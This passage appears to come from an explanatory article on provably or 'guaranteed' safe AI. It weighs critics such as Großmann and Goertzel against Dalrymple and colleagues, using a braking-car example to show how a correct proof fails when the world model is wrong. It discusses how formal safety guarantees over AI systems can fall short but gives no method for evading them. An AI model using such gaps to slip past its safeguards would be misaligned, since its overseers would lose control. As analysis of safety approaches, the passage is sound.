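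Nobody can build such a filter for an open-ended AI system, because the harm an output does depends on what happens after it leaves the system. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a company optimise how a drug binds to a protein. The work seems harmless, but a dangerous pathogen that relies on a similar binding may already exist unnoticed or emerge later. No analysis of the AI's weights would reveal this. Großmann accepts guaranteed safe AI as a different route to safety, but objects that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the world model. He adds that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption.

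The objection predates the proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that "provably safe" AGI is feasible. He argued that even if a design were provably safe under current physics, the proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised their theories.

A proof can fail in this way for much more ordinary reasons. Suppose a controller drives a car at 20 metres per second and brakes whenever an obstacle is within 40 metres. In the world model, the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops within 25 metres, and a verifier can prove that it never hits a stationary obstacle first seen more than 25 metres away. On ice, the brakes may slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. It then needs 100 metres to stop, so it can hit an obstacle 40 metres away even though the proof contains no error.

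Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this problem. They ask that the world model cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes, much as a relaxation overestimates the range of a network's outputs. A model that allows for ice would make the controller brake at 100 metres or more. They also argue that tests depend on assumptions, such as the assumption that deployment inputs resemble test inputs. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can examine them and make the car slow down when its sensors detect ice.

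The critics' objection matters more for some tasks than for others. For the aircraft networks or the software libraries, the specification is fairly easy to write, and progress has come from better verifiers and better ways of finding proofs. For a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct", which Tegmark and Omohundro set aside in favour of easier problems, nobody has a specification to give to a verifier. A practical polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems would greatly speed up work on the networks and libraries, but it would not provide the specification missing for the extinction requirement.
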